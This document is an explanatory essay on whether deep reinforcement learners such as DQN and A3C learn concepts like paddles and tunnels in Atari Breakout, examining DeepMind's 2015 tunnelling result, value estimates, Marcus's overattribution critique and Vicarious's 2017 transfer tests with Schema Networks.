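# Do deep reinforcement learners learn concepts such as walls and paddles? Evidence from transfer tests

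## How a network learns Breakout, and what a transfer test is for

Deep reinforcement learning trains a many-layered neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. In February 2015, the London company DeepMind published a program trained this way, the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score alone. In Breakout, it dug a tunnel through a wall of bricks, which its makers described as a far-sighted strategy. In 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the program knew nothing about walls or tunnels, citing a similar program that failed when experimenters raised the paddle by a few pixels. He called crediting DQN with such knowledge "overattribution", a term from the study of animal minds.

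Researchers disagree about what a network has learned when it plays a game well, and most of the evidence comes from transfer tests. In a transfer test, experimenters train a network on one version of a game, change the game, and watch what the network does. How much the test can prove depends on the details of the game and the training.

### The game

Breakout began as an arcade machine in 1976, but the programs in this dispute play the 1978 version for the Atari 2600 home console. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks at the top. A brick vanishes when the ball hits it. Under Atari's published rules, red and orange bricks score seven points, yellow and green four, and aqua and blue one. Each colour has its own row, with the highest-scoring rows at the top. The game ends when the player has missed five balls. A second wall appears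 after the first is cleared, and clearing both gives the maximum score of 864 points, which works out at 18 bricks a row.

Researchers run the game in an emulator, software that imitates the old console. In the current standard version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, four actions replace the console's knob: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. Fire serves the ball, and nothing happens until the player presses it, so many research set-ups press it automatically. The paddle moves only along a line near the bottom of the screen. Chance plays little part in the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers evaluate programs that play Atari games, reports that in almost all the games a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome unless researchers add noise.

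### Learning from reward

The usual definitions appear in Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent, which here means the learning program, receives a state (what the screen shows) and selects an action. The game then supplies a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training aims at a policy with the largest possible expected return, where the return counts future rewards at a discount:

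R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, determines how much future points count. If γ is 0.99, a point scored now counts in full, and a point scored a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point.

One route to a good policy is to estimate, for each state s and action a, the return that follows from taking a in s and playing as well as possible afterwards. This quantity is the action value, Q(s, a). An agent with accurate action values needs no further plan, since it can simply take whichever action has the highest. Q-learning improves the estimates by comparing each one with a better-informed estimate from one step later. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

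r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ now available. Suppose the estimate for "left" in some state is 2.0. The agent moves left, a brick vanishes, the reward is 1, and the best estimate in the new state is 1.5. With γ at 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or 2.485, and training shifts the network's weights so that the estimate for "left" in that state comes out a little nearer to 2.485 next time.

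As Mnih and colleagues note, a reward directly changes only the value of the state and action just before it, and it reaches earlier ones through many later updates. In Breakout the ball takes a while to travel from the paddle to the wall, so the value of breaking a brick has to be passed back step by step to the stroke that sent the ball there. No part of the procedure is specific to balls, bricks or paddles. If the network comes to represent them, it does so because this made its estimates of future reward more accurate.

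### DQN and A3C

There are far too many possible screens to list, so DQN uses a neural network to estimate the action values. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how the 2013 forerunner of DQN prepared its input, and the 2015 program did much the same. The program shrinks the console's picture from 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. It uses only one frame in three or four, and stacks the last four of these as input because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is going. The program also reduces every change in the score to −1, 0 or +1, so hitting a red brick in the top row earns the same reward as hitting a blue one in the bottom row, even though Atari's rules give them different points.

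The stack of frames passes through three convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input (8 by 8 pixels in the first layer), and each filter responds to a local pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. A fully connected layer follows, with a separate weight for every position, and then an output layer gives one estimate of Q per action, four in Breakout. This matters to the dispute because the filters would respond to a slightly higher paddle much as before, but the fully connected layer would receive their signal through weights that training had not adjusted for a paddle in that position.

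Training repeats a short cycle, most of which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already laid down:

1. The program takes the action with the highest estimate or, now and then, a random one, so that it also tries moves it currently rates low.
2. It stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a memory that pools many games.
3. It draws old records at random from this memory, computes the target for each and adjusts the weights to bring the estimates closer to the targets.
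4. From time to time it copies the weights into a second network, which supplies the targets. This addition of 2015 stops the targets from shifting with every adjustment.

Training on stored records is called experience replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly alike, so a network that trains on them in order learns from a narrow, skewed sample. Drawing records at random from the memory makes the sample more varied, and each record can be used many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's account for general readers, reports that performance fell severely when the company switched replay off. The same design, with the same settings, beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The Breakout network trained only on Breakout, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* puts its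 training run at 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed.

In 2017, experimenters tested DeepMind's 2016 successor system, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), on altered Breakout. A3C can use the same convolutional network but has two kinds of output: a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and an estimate of the value of the current state. Training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than that estimate and less probable when it turns out worse. Instead of using the replay memory, A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel. The copies are at different points in the game, so their data are varied enough to keep the training stable.

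### Two accounts of the same score

Kumaran and Hassabis observe that people new to Breakout quickly play well because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. DQN started without that knowledge, and researchers disagree about what it had learned by the end of training.

Suppose the ball is falling towards the lower left of the screen while the paddle is in the middle. A player with the concept "paddle" treats the bar as something that sends balls back, so it moves the bar left to get under the ball. It would expect any flat movable bar to work the same way, even one that was higher up or a different colour. Another player might have learned only contingencies, which are links between a particular kind of input and the action that brings reward there. It also moves left, because "left" has brought more reward than "right" in pictures with a bright dot and a bright strip in those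 positions, but it has no expectations about bars in general. The two players can finish the ordinary game with identical scores, because the strip's height and colour never change and no situation forces the players to act differently. If an experimenter raises the paddle, the player with the concept should only need to move a little sooner. The player with contingencies has learned nothing about this kind of picture, so its behaviour could be almost anything.

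A program can score well without learning even contingencies. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tests a deliberately crude program, the Brute, which does little more than remember and repeat the best sequence of moves it has found so far. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. The experimenters then ran the training again with unreliable controls, so that at each step the emulator had a one-in-four chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN scored 673 before and 687 after. Breakout was not among the five games in this experiment, but the results make it unlikely that DQN's scores in general come from memorised sequences of moves. It must be responding to the screen. The experiment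 doesn't show which features of the screen it responds to, because unreliable controls don't change how anything looks or where it is placed.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a small example of that remaining problem. A network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons and passes an ordinary test on new pictures. But in both the training and test pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. On pictures that break this pattern, the network does no better than chance, because it learned the positions of the objects instead of their shapes. A cue like this, which predicts success in training but isn't what the task is about, is called a shortcut. Testing on more pictures with the same pattern would never have exposed it.

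### What counts as a concept

No experiment with a video game can test for concepts in some senses of the word. Philosophers, for example, often require that whoever has a concept can combine it freely with others in thought. Transfer tests are better suited to a more modest definition, in which a concept is a representation of a kind of thing that guides behaviour across changes of place, appearance and task. The evidence for a concept in this sense is what the agent does, so the same standard can apply to a person, a pigeon or a network.

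Psychologists test animals in much the same way. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which compares pigeon and human cognition, describes a task in which a pigeon sees a red or green light on a middle key and earns a reward for choosing the side key of the same colour. The bird may have learned a rule about sameness, or only what to peck after red and what to peck after green. To find out, experimenters switch to blue and yellow. Pigeons show some transfer, but this may be only because the new colours resemble the old ones. The evidence is more convincing when birds trained on shapes can also match colours. Pigeons' accuracy usually drops at first, perhaps only because they are wary of new things. A network has no wariness, but an unfamiliar image can still disrupt its outputs in ways that have little to do with what it has learned about paddles. A learner may therefore pass a transfer test only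 because the new stimuli resemble the old ones, or fail it only because they are unfamiliar.

Having a concept in this sense is a matter of degree. *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* grades transfer by comparing each animal's performance in its last three sessions in one condition with its first three in a harder one. Transfer counted as full if performance did not drop significantly, and as partial if it dropped but stayed above chance (33% correct). Monkeys and tree shrews always showed at least some transfer, while rats showed none in half of the cases. Similarly, a Breakout program could cope with a green paddle but fail with a raised one. Such a program would have learned more than a table of pixel patterns, but much less than what people mean by a paddle.

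An agent could also have one concept without another. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* distinguishes relational concepts from perceptual ones, such as "person", which pigeons can extend to photographs they have never seen. "Paddle" is largely perceptual, but "tunnel" depends on a relation, since a tunnel is a gap that leads through a wall to the space behind it.

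### Changing the game

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a test zero-shot if the agent gets no training in the altered situations beforehand. With such training, the result would mix what the agent had already learned with what it learned in the altered situations. The survey allows an agent to adjust within a single game if it has the memory to do so. DQN has almost none, because its network receives only the last four frames. With its weights fixed, DQN cannot use two misses with a raised paddle to correct its play on the third ball, as a person could.

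A common measure is the gap between average return in training and in testing. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, since a policy that presses buttons at random has no gap. They also point out that Atari researchers have mostly tested agents on the same game they trained on. When a network trains on many versions of a game, the test versions can fall inside or outside the range it trained on. Ordinary Breakout has only one paddle height, so any other height is outside that range. Such a test is demanding. Among benchmarks that only generate their levels at random, Kirk and colleagues found none that trains agents on a single level and tests them on all the others, probably because it would be so difficult.

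Experimenters can change a game's appearance, its layout, or its rules or goals. New colours or a patterned background change the appearance but not the situation. A higher paddle, or a wall with a column of bricks missing, changes the layout. Changing the rules alters what follows from an action, and changing the goals alters what earns reward. The twelve variants on Atari's cartridge include examples of such changes. In one, the wall is invisible except when the ball hits a brick, and in another, Breakthru, the ball passes straight through the bricks instead of bouncing off.

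What a failure shows depends on what was changed. If new colours ruin an agent's play, its policy probably depended on the old ones, and if a shift of a few pixels ruins it, the policy probably depended on exact positions. Failure at Breakthru would show much less, because even an agent with a good concept of a brick would have learned to aim with a ball that bounces. When the goal changes, often no single policy can succeed in both the old game and the new one unless the agent gets some sign of what now earns reward. Tests that change the rules or the reward are also rarer, partly because it is easier to rearrange or recolour a game than to rebuild its engine. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting layout, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the rules.

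The three kinds sometimes overlap. Raising the paddle changes the layout but not the rules, yet it also gives the player less time to get under the ball, because the ball reaches the paddle's height sooner.

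## The Breakout tunnel: what the program did and what was said of it

DeepMind's 2015 tunnelling result comes from ordinary Breakout, with the paddle and wall in their usual places. The evidence about what DQN had learned is therefore its play in the game it trained on and the estimates its network produced as it played.

### What DeepMind reported

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Nature*, 26 February 2015), made the tunnel famous but mentions it only in a parenthesis near the end, as an example of "a relatively long-term strategy". They write that the agent follows "the optimal strategy" of first digging a tunnel around the side of the wall and then sending the ball through to the back, where it destroys many bricks. A supplementary video shows how the agent's play developed during training, and a supplementary figure tracks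 the network's estimates through a stretch of play.

Mnih and colleagues reported 50 million training frames, not 200 million, apparently because they counted only the one frame in four on which the agent chose an action. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so the agent made 15 decisions a second. The method was partly tuned to Breakout, which was one of five games on which the team tried out settings, such as the learning rate, before fixing them for all 49.

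*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up from the same company, gives DQN's average score in Breakout as 401.2 points, against 31.8 for a professional games tester and 1.7 for a program that pressed buttons at random. DQN played 30 games of up to five minutes, each starting after a random number of idle frames, and chose one move in 20 at random. The tester played about 20 games under the same time limit, after around two hours of practice.

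Because the emulator is deterministic, Nair and colleagues added a second check. They started the agent from 100 positions in a human professional's games and counted only the points it won from there. DQN averaged 303.9 and the human 27.9. The time limit was also longer, at 30 minutes, so DQN's drop from 401.2 doesn't measure exactly how much the unfamiliar positions lowered its score. But DQN still scored about ten times as much as the human from positions that another player had reached, which is hard to explain by a memorised sequence of moves.

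Neither score shows that the agent tunnelled. A full wall is worth 432 points, and a patient player could earn most of them from below, row by row. The tester's 31.8 points are fewer than the 36 for clearing the two bottom rows, which suggests that the tester seldom got the ball behind the wall. The *Nature* paper's evidence for the tunnel is the video and the figure, and neither shows how often the agent dug one.

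Another study, *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy and colleagues, 2016), suggests that a DQN playing Breakout tunnelled regularly. It sorts the situations that the agent met into clusters. In three of these, the agent was carving a tunnel on the left side of the wall. In one the ball was heading towards the tunnel, in another it was on the right, and in the third it was coming back down after hitting bricks. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. The agent then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could.

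### The rise in the value estimate

The supplementary figure in the *Nature* paper plots the state value, the network's estimate of the total discounted reward still to come. The estimate is about 17 at two moments when the agent is clearing bricks from the lowest level, with a small peak at each brick. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top, and to above 23 after the breakthrough. The ball then bounces around the upper part of the wall and clears many bricks without help from the paddle.

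The value estimate of 21 matters most for the dispute. At that moment the agent has not yet received the rewards from behind the wall, so the estimate must depend on something on the screen that preceded such rewards in training. *Graying the Black Box* reports the same pattern, with the value rising gradually as fewer bricks remain in the tunnel and peaking when the tunnel is open.

### How digging can pay without a concept of a tunnel

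A simplified calculation shows why the value should rise. Let each brick earn a reward of 1, and let the ball hit a brick once every k decisions. If we count the first hit as happening now, the discounted return is

1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + γ³ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵏ)

DeepMind set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99. When the ball travels down to the paddle and back up between brick hits, the number of steps between hits, k, might be 50, or a little over three seconds of play. The return is then about 2.5. When the ball is trapped between the wall and the top of the screen, k might be 5, and the return is about 20.4. The return is higher behind the wall because the agent waits far less time for each brick, even though the bricks are worth the same in both cases.

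The higher value then spreads to the positions that lead up to a breakthrough. Take a tunnel through all six rows, with 50 decisions between one hit and the next until the ball is through. The value at each hit is 1 plus the value at the next hit multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605:

| Tunnel bricks left, counting the one the ball is hitting | Value at that moment |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
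| 4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 13.3 |
| None: the ball is behind the wall | 20.4 |

An agent that never broke through would have a value of 2.5 at every hit, so even the first brick of a tunnel is worth slightly more than a brick elsewhere. This calculation ignores the scattering of the ball in the real game and the fact that the fast run must end because a wall has only 108 bricks. Ignoring the limit on bricks matters little, since at this pace the first 60 hits already supply 95% of the value of 20.4.

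Training can find this slope by accident. Volodymyr Mnih, the paper's first author, told Choi in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* that the system learns "essentially by pressing keys randomly" and working out when this leads to high scores. At first all its moves were random, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames. Eventually the wall wears thin somewhere and a ball gets through. The burst of hits that follows raises the estimates for screens with the ball behind the wall. Q-learning then passes the increase back to the screens just before the breakthrough, and later to screens in which one column is missing only a few bricks.

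The angle at which the ball leaves the paddle depends partly on where it hits. Some moves therefore send the ball towards the thin column more often than others, and the estimates for those moves rise slightly above the rest. The agent then chooses them more often, breaks through more often and stores more records of breakthroughs to train on. Over many rounds, its policy drifts towards digging. For this to happen, the network only has to give higher numbers to pictures with a dark strip in one corner of the wall than to pictures without it. It does not need a representation of a passage through a barrier.

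During training, every brick earned DQN the same reward of 1, so the higher points on the upper rows, which might lead a human player to dig a tunnel, gave it no reason to do so. It tunneled because the ball hit bricks faster behind the wall. This may also have been safer, because DQN could not miss a ball while it was bouncing there, and losing a ball in training counted as the end of the game, with no further reward.

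DQN also couldn't simulate what would happen if it dug the tunnel. Mnih and colleagues describe their algorithm as model-free, meaning that it doesn't explicitly estimate how the game will respond to an action. A person might picture the ball bouncing around behind the bricks and decide to dig, but DQN could anticipate later rewards only through estimates it had learned from earlier games.

The real estimates are flatter than the ones in the table, and they start much higher. Under the formula above, a steady value of 17 would require a hit about every six decisions, or every 0.4 seconds. The ball can hardly hit that often if it has to return to the paddle each time. The estimate of 17 may be too high, or it may already include the fast hits from a later tunnel, which would mean that the network predicted the tunnel while the agent was still clearing the lowest bricks.

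There is good reason to suspect that DQN's value estimates in Breakout were at least partly inflated. The target in Q-learning uses the largest of several estimates, and when estimates contain random errors, the largest is often too high. Training then passes the error back to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) introduces a version of DQN designed to reduce this bias. From the human starting points, it averaged 338.7 in Breakout, and 368.9 after further tuning, compared with DQN's 303.9. These scores don't measure how inflated the original estimates were, but they are a reason not to treat 17 or 23 as an accurate forecast. The rise in the estimates before the breakthrough is better evidence than their level.

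### From "learns" to "realizes"

Accounts of the episode differ in how much they attribute to the program. The *Nature* paper says that the agent "learns the optimal strategy", which is mainly a claim about behaviour. A policy can match the best strategy without representing it as a strategy. Whether tunnelling is optimal is a separate question, and the paper does not compare it with other ways of playing.

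Mnih and colleagues use the word "concepts" in the paper when they credit deep networks in general with learning concepts such as object categories from raw data. They are more careful about DQN itself, writing that reward shapes its internal representations towards features of the game that help it to estimate value. Such a feature could be a tunnel or a patch of dark pixels that usually accompanies one.

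In DeepMind's post for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis went further, describing "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" that let DQN reach "the maximum attainable score", with the tunnel as their example. The second phrase does not fit DQN's average of 401.2, which is less than half of the 864 points available. A year later, Mnih and colleagues reported that a version of A3C with added memory averaged 766.8 from the human starting points, where DQN had scored 303.9. These results show that DQN was some way from playing the game perfectly, but they don't refute the claim that tunnelling is the best strategy, since the later program may have tunnelled too and lost fewer balls.

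"Far-sighted" is better supported, though the discount factor limits how much later rewards count. At 15 decisions a second, a reward counts for 37% of its value if it is a hundred steps, or nearly seven seconds, away, and for about 1% if it is half a minute away. Opening a tunnel takes several trips of the ball, so the agent is responding to rewards well beyond the next hit. It did badly in games with longer gaps between effort and reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, which the *Nature* paper gives as an example of a game that demands longer planning, DQN scored nothing and the human tester scored 4,366.7. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, likewise reported that the system struggled to connect actions with distant consequences.

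Journalists used verbs that suggest insight. Jacobson (2015) wrote in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS, that DQN "figured out how to tunnel through the wall", something the research team had not thought of. This is good evidence that nobody had programmed the tunnel in, but it has no bearing on how the network represents what it does. In the more restrained caption of a clip accompanying *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, an article by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015), the computer "finds and exploits the optimal strategy" after 600 games.

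The strongest wording, which later drew criticism, comes from the caption of a widely shared video. As quoted by Marcus (2018) in *Deep Learning*, it states that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel is "the most effective technique to beat the game". To realize this, a player must have a belief about tunnels and compare it with beliefs about other techniques. DQN compares only the estimated returns of single actions, such as moving left or right. The value curve cannot support the caption's description, because the same curve would appear whether or not the network represented a tunnel as such.

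The caption probably comes from a video by Károly Zsolnai of TU Wien rather than from DeepMind. Let's Play Index's *Google DeepMind's Deep Q-learning playing Atari Breakout!* records more than 1.3 million views for the video. In TU Wien's *Fun with DeepMind's Deep Q-learning*, Zsolnai describes working with a modified copy of the code that DeepMind had released. If this is the right video, the most quoted description of the tunnel refers to a network that someone outside DeepMind trained for four hours, while DeepMind's runs took 12 to 14 days.

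### What Hassabis said at the time

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote both the *Nature* paper and the post about far-sighted strategies, was more cautious when reporters asked what the program had learned. According to Jacobson, he said that DQN can't transfer what it learned from one situation to the next, which even toddlers can do. He told Bloomberg, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *How Google's new AI plays video games like a human* (2015), that "we wouldn't say yet it's building conceptual knowledge or abstract knowledge". In the same sentence, though, he described the program as "mastering and understanding the structure of these games".

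It isn't clear how much he meant to concede about transfer. Gibney writes that after mastering one game, the system is no better at the next. Each game had a separate network, so nothing could have carried over from Pong to Breakout. A network could also have a good concept of a paddle within one game and still fail to transfer it to another. The later dispute was about a narrower kind of transfer, from ordinary Breakout to Breakout with a small change, and the 2015 paper contains no test of that. Still, DeepMind's most prominent spokesman had declined to credit DQN with conceptual knowledge three years before Marcus objected that it had learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios".

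The 2015 evidence supports the claim that DQN anticipated rewards. Its estimates rose before the rewards arrived, and its play led towards positions that would score several seconds later, which goes beyond reacting to the ball. Either a concept of a tunnel or a set of learned contingencies could explain this. If the network represented a tunnel as a gap leading to the space behind the wall, its estimates should also rise for a gap in the middle, and the agent should aim at it. But a gap in the middle might have no such effect if the network had only linked high returns to missing bricks near the left edge. In ordinary Breakout, an agent that always digs on the left will produce the same scores and the same rising curve either way. Experimenters could separate the two explanations only by putting the tunnel somewhere else, as a later team did.

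## The 2017 Breakout variations and Marcus's conclusion from them

In 2017 Vicarious, a Californian company developing an alternative to deep reinforcement learning, tested A3C on altered versions of Breakout. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the paddle was raised by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.60 points and the company's own program averaged 41.42. Marcus based his argument about DQN on this experiment a few months later. The gap between the two programs is large, but the published results omit some of the scores needed to interpret it.

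### The altered games

Vicarious wrote its own version of Breakout so that it could change the layout easily. Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the notes to the published code, set out the scoring: the player gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when it gets past the paddle. Scores can therefore be negative. Kansky and colleagues tested five variations:

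- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher than usual.
- **Middle wall:** a solid barrier stands in the middle of the screen, and the player has to aim around it to reach the bricks.
- **Random target:** a block of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any part of it and reappears somewhere else.
- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and three balls start in such a way that a perfect player could keep them all in the air. The best possible score is zero.
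- **Half negative bricks:** bricks of some colours cost a point instead of earning one, and they fill one half of the wall.

Raising the paddle changes the game least, because a player can play almost as before. The middle wall and the random target require the player to aim differently, and juggling requires deciding which ball to save first. Kansky and colleagues write that A3C's failure "comes as no surprise", since the policy it had learned no longer applied. That reason explains A3C's trouble with the middle wall better than its trouble with the raised paddle.

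For the first four variations, Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of the standard game. They ran the training five times and averaged the scores of the two best runs. One version of A3C received only the colour picture. Another also received 34 maps of the screen, four showing what kind of object each pixel belonged to and 30 showing the individual pixels of the paddle. They trained the rival program, the Schema Network, on 100,000 frames of a version called Mini Breakout and averaged its scores over all five runs.

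### How a Schema Network works

Unlike A3C and DQN, a Schema Network learns to predict how the game will respond, and a separate planner uses those predictions to choose actions.

The Schema Network's input is a list of entities, each with a position and a set of yes-or-no attributes. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was an entity. There were 53 attributes for parts of objects: 21 for a brick, 30 for the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. As the technical blog borea17 explains, a handcrafted program converted each picture into this list, so the Schema Network did not have to find the objects in the picture itself.

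The network's knowledge consists of small rules called schemas. A schema lists conditions that must all hold and predicts one event in the next frame. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post about the work for a wider audience, gives the example of a rule that the paddle will move left if the player presses "left" and the space to its left is empty. Several schemas can predict the same event. A ball may reverse direction because it has met the paddle or because it has met a brick, for instance, and one satisfied rule is enough. If each condition or rule holds with some probability p, the network combines them as follows:

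AND = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The AND formula joins the conditions within a rule, and the OR formula joins the rules that predict the same event. Nothing in these games happens by chance, so every p is 0 or 1 and the formulas reduce to "all of these" and "any of these". If no rule predicts that an object will move, the network predicts by default that it will stay where it is.

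To learn the rules for an event, the program collects cases in which the event did or did not occur, together with the attributes of the entity and its near neighbours just beforehand. It then adds rules one at a time. Each new rule must account for some occurrences that the earlier rules missed, and it must never predict an occurrence that did not happen. The program also removes conditions that a rule can do without. Overall it tries to minimise

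(wrong predictions ÷ number of cases) + C × (number of conditions in the rules)

where C sets the penalty for complexity. The ban on false predictions makes sense only if the same circumstances always have the same result, so Kansky and colleagues removed contradictory cases from the data. They name chance events and uncertain perception as problems for later work.

To plan, the program runs the rules forward from the current screen to find which rewards look reachable within a fixed number of steps, and picks the one that would come soonest. It then works backwards from that reward to find the actions that lead to it. For a brick to break, the ball must be next to it; for the ball to get there, it must have left the paddle at a certain place and angle; and for that, the paddle must have moved in time. If the search finds no such actions, the program tries another reward. It also looks for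 a plan that avoids losing points. It then carries out the actions it has found and plans again.

A schema's conditions describe positions relative to one another. For example, a rule might be that a falling ball bounces when a paddle pixel is directly beneath it, which applies at any height. The Schema Network was therefore almost certain to transfer what it had learned about bouncing to a raised paddle, as long as the handcrafted program still labelled the paddle correctly. The network had to learn what a paddle does, but not how to recognise one or that its height doesn't affect how it works.

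### The scores

The table gives the average points per game for the standard version and the first four variations. Each game lasted at most 2,500 frames, and neither program had any training on the variations. The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores were spread.

| Version | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object maps | Schema Network |
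|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network did well throughout, and its juggling was nearly perfect. It scored slightly more with the raised paddle than in the standard game, perhaps because the ball travels a shorter distance and hits more bricks in 2,500 frames. Kansky and colleagues state that it beat the better version of A3C by more than one standard deviation in every case. In juggling it only just did so, with a lead of 17.41 points and a standard deviation of 17.39.

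They also tested progressive networks, an extension of A3C that keeps a frozen copy of the network trained on the old game and trains a new one linked to it. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, the progressive network needed considerable training to learn the middle-wall version. The Schema Network played that version well from the start and learned nothing new from further practice.

The half-negative test examined whether the programs had learned which bricks cause which rewards. Both trained on walls in which good and bad bricks were mixed at random, with about a third of them bad. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so a player that knew the colours could aim for the good side. The published paper and a draft of *Schema Networks* (2017) on Vicarious's website give different results:

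| Program | Published paper | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, picture only | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 5.95 ± 5.53 |
| A3C, picture and object maps | 1.55 ± 6.41 | −1.75 ± 6.93 |
| Schema Network | 5.77 ± 4.30 | 6.34 ± 4.53 |

A3C with only the picture did almost as well as the Schema Network in the draft, but worst of all in the published version. The Schema Network was trained on 200,000 frames in the published version, up from 100,000 in the draft, so Vicarious may have repeated the experiment. Even so, a result that changes this much between versions is weak evidence about what A3C had learned.

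Even the published scores can be explained without a general inability to learn causes. In training, a third of the bricks are bad, so a player that ignores colour still gains an average of one-third of a point per brick. A3C could therefore do reasonably well by hitting whatever it could reach. In the test, a player that does this gains nothing from bricks on average and loses points for each missed ball.

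### What the results leave out

The most important omission is A3C's score in the standard game. Kansky and colleagues correctly explain that A3C has no zero-shot score for this game because it trained on it, but its ordinary score would have shown how much worse it played when the paddle moved. In its post, Vicarious says A3C reached "expert scores" in the original game but doesn't give a number. The Breakout tables also lack a score for random play. Since a player loses points for every missed ball, 0.60 might be much better than random.

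A3C's average score of 0.60 had a standard deviation of 20.05, so the agent did not consistently miss the ball. Scores of about 21 in half of the games and about −19 in the other half would produce similar figures. Kansky and colleagues do not report the two runs separately, so it is unclear whether one coped with the raised paddle while the other failed completely, or both were erratic. Using only the best two of five runs probably raised A3C's average, so this choice is unlikely to have caused its low scores, but two runs are too few to show what such agents usually learn.

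A3C also had little training, only 200,000 frames, whereas DeepMind trained DQN on 50 million. After 200,000 frames, DQN was still choosing about four-fifths of its moves at random. Vicarious's game may be easier to learn, and Kansky and colleagues state that training levelled off within 200,000 frames in the coloured-brick experiment. But they also report that, within 100,000 frames, A3C learned Mini Breakout less reliably than the Schema Network did. Without the missing score, it is hard to rule out that A3C played the ordinary game badly too.

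Vicarious's post does include the missing comparisons for another game, its own version of Space Invaders. A3C averaged 44.2 points out of a possible 50, and random play averaged −8.65. When Vicarious raised the bunkers that shelter the player by 3%, A3C averaged 34.5, random play −9.19 and the Schema Network 45.4. A3C therefore kept about 83% of its lead over random play. With only one alien, A3C did worse than random play, scoring 6.94 against 7.45, though even the Schema Network scored only 9.7. These results suggest that a small change of layout need not ruin an A3C agent's play, and that the damage depends on what has changed.

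### How much difference does a raised paddle make?

Some simple geometry helps to narrow down why A3C might have failed. Suppose the ball falls v pixels per frame while drifting h pixels sideways. If the paddle is d pixels higher than usual, the ball reaches it d/v frames sooner. In that time it would have drifted a further

d × h/v

pixels, so the meeting point shifts by this amount. A player with a concept of a paddle should correct for the shift, but a player who makes no correction at all may still return the ball.

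Kansky and colleagues do not give the exact height or the speeds, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If the paddle is three pixels higher and the ball falls at 45 degrees, so that h and v are equal, the meeting point shifts by three pixels. Vicarious's paddle has 30 pixels, which makes it 15 pixels wide if they form two rows. A player who centres it on the old landing point has about seven pixels to spare on each side and returns the ball easily. The player would miss only if the ball moved more than about two and a half pixels sideways for each pixel it fell.

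The player also has less time. If the paddle moves two pixels per frame and the ball falls one, a player who always arrives at the last moment is now six pixels short of the old landing point. If the new landing point is farther along its path, the player would be nine pixels from the ball and would miss. The lost time would not affect a player who usually arrives early.

So an agent that played exactly as before would miss some balls, mainly those at shallow angles and those it used to reach just in time, but return many others. If A3C had been playing at an expert level, failing to correct for the new height probably wouldn't explain a collapse on its own. More likely, the unfamiliar image disrupted the network so much that it no longer moved the paddle to the usual spot. This could easily happen because the weights in the fully connected layer are specific to positions.

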